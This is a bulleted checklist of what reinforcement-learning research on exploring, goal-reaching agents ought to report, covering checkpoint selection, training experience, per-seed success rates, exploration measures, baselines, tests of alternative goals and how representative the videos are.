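- **How people chose what to show.** The number of configurations they tried, the score they used to choose between them, the rule for picking a checkpoint, and whether they ran the chosen version again with new seeds.
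- **How much experience the agent had.** All simulator steps, including any in copied worlds, and the time a physical robot would need.
- **How it behaved at the goal.** Success rate, arrival time and time spent at the goal, with results for each group of goals and each seed as well as the average.
- **How the researchers measured exploration.** The variables and cell size, whether the count covers all of training or only the final policy, and how often the trained agent can return to places it found.
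- **What they compared it with.** An agent that does nothing, one that acts at random, one trained on a well-designed reward and, for tests of adaptation, one that starts without practice.
- **Which goals they tested for.** The alternative explanations they considered, what each one predicted, and the tests the agent failed.
- **How typical the videos are.** How often the behaviour occurred, and some episodes picked at random. A humanoid that vaults a wall once in 200 attempts and one that does so every time can look the same in a single clip.
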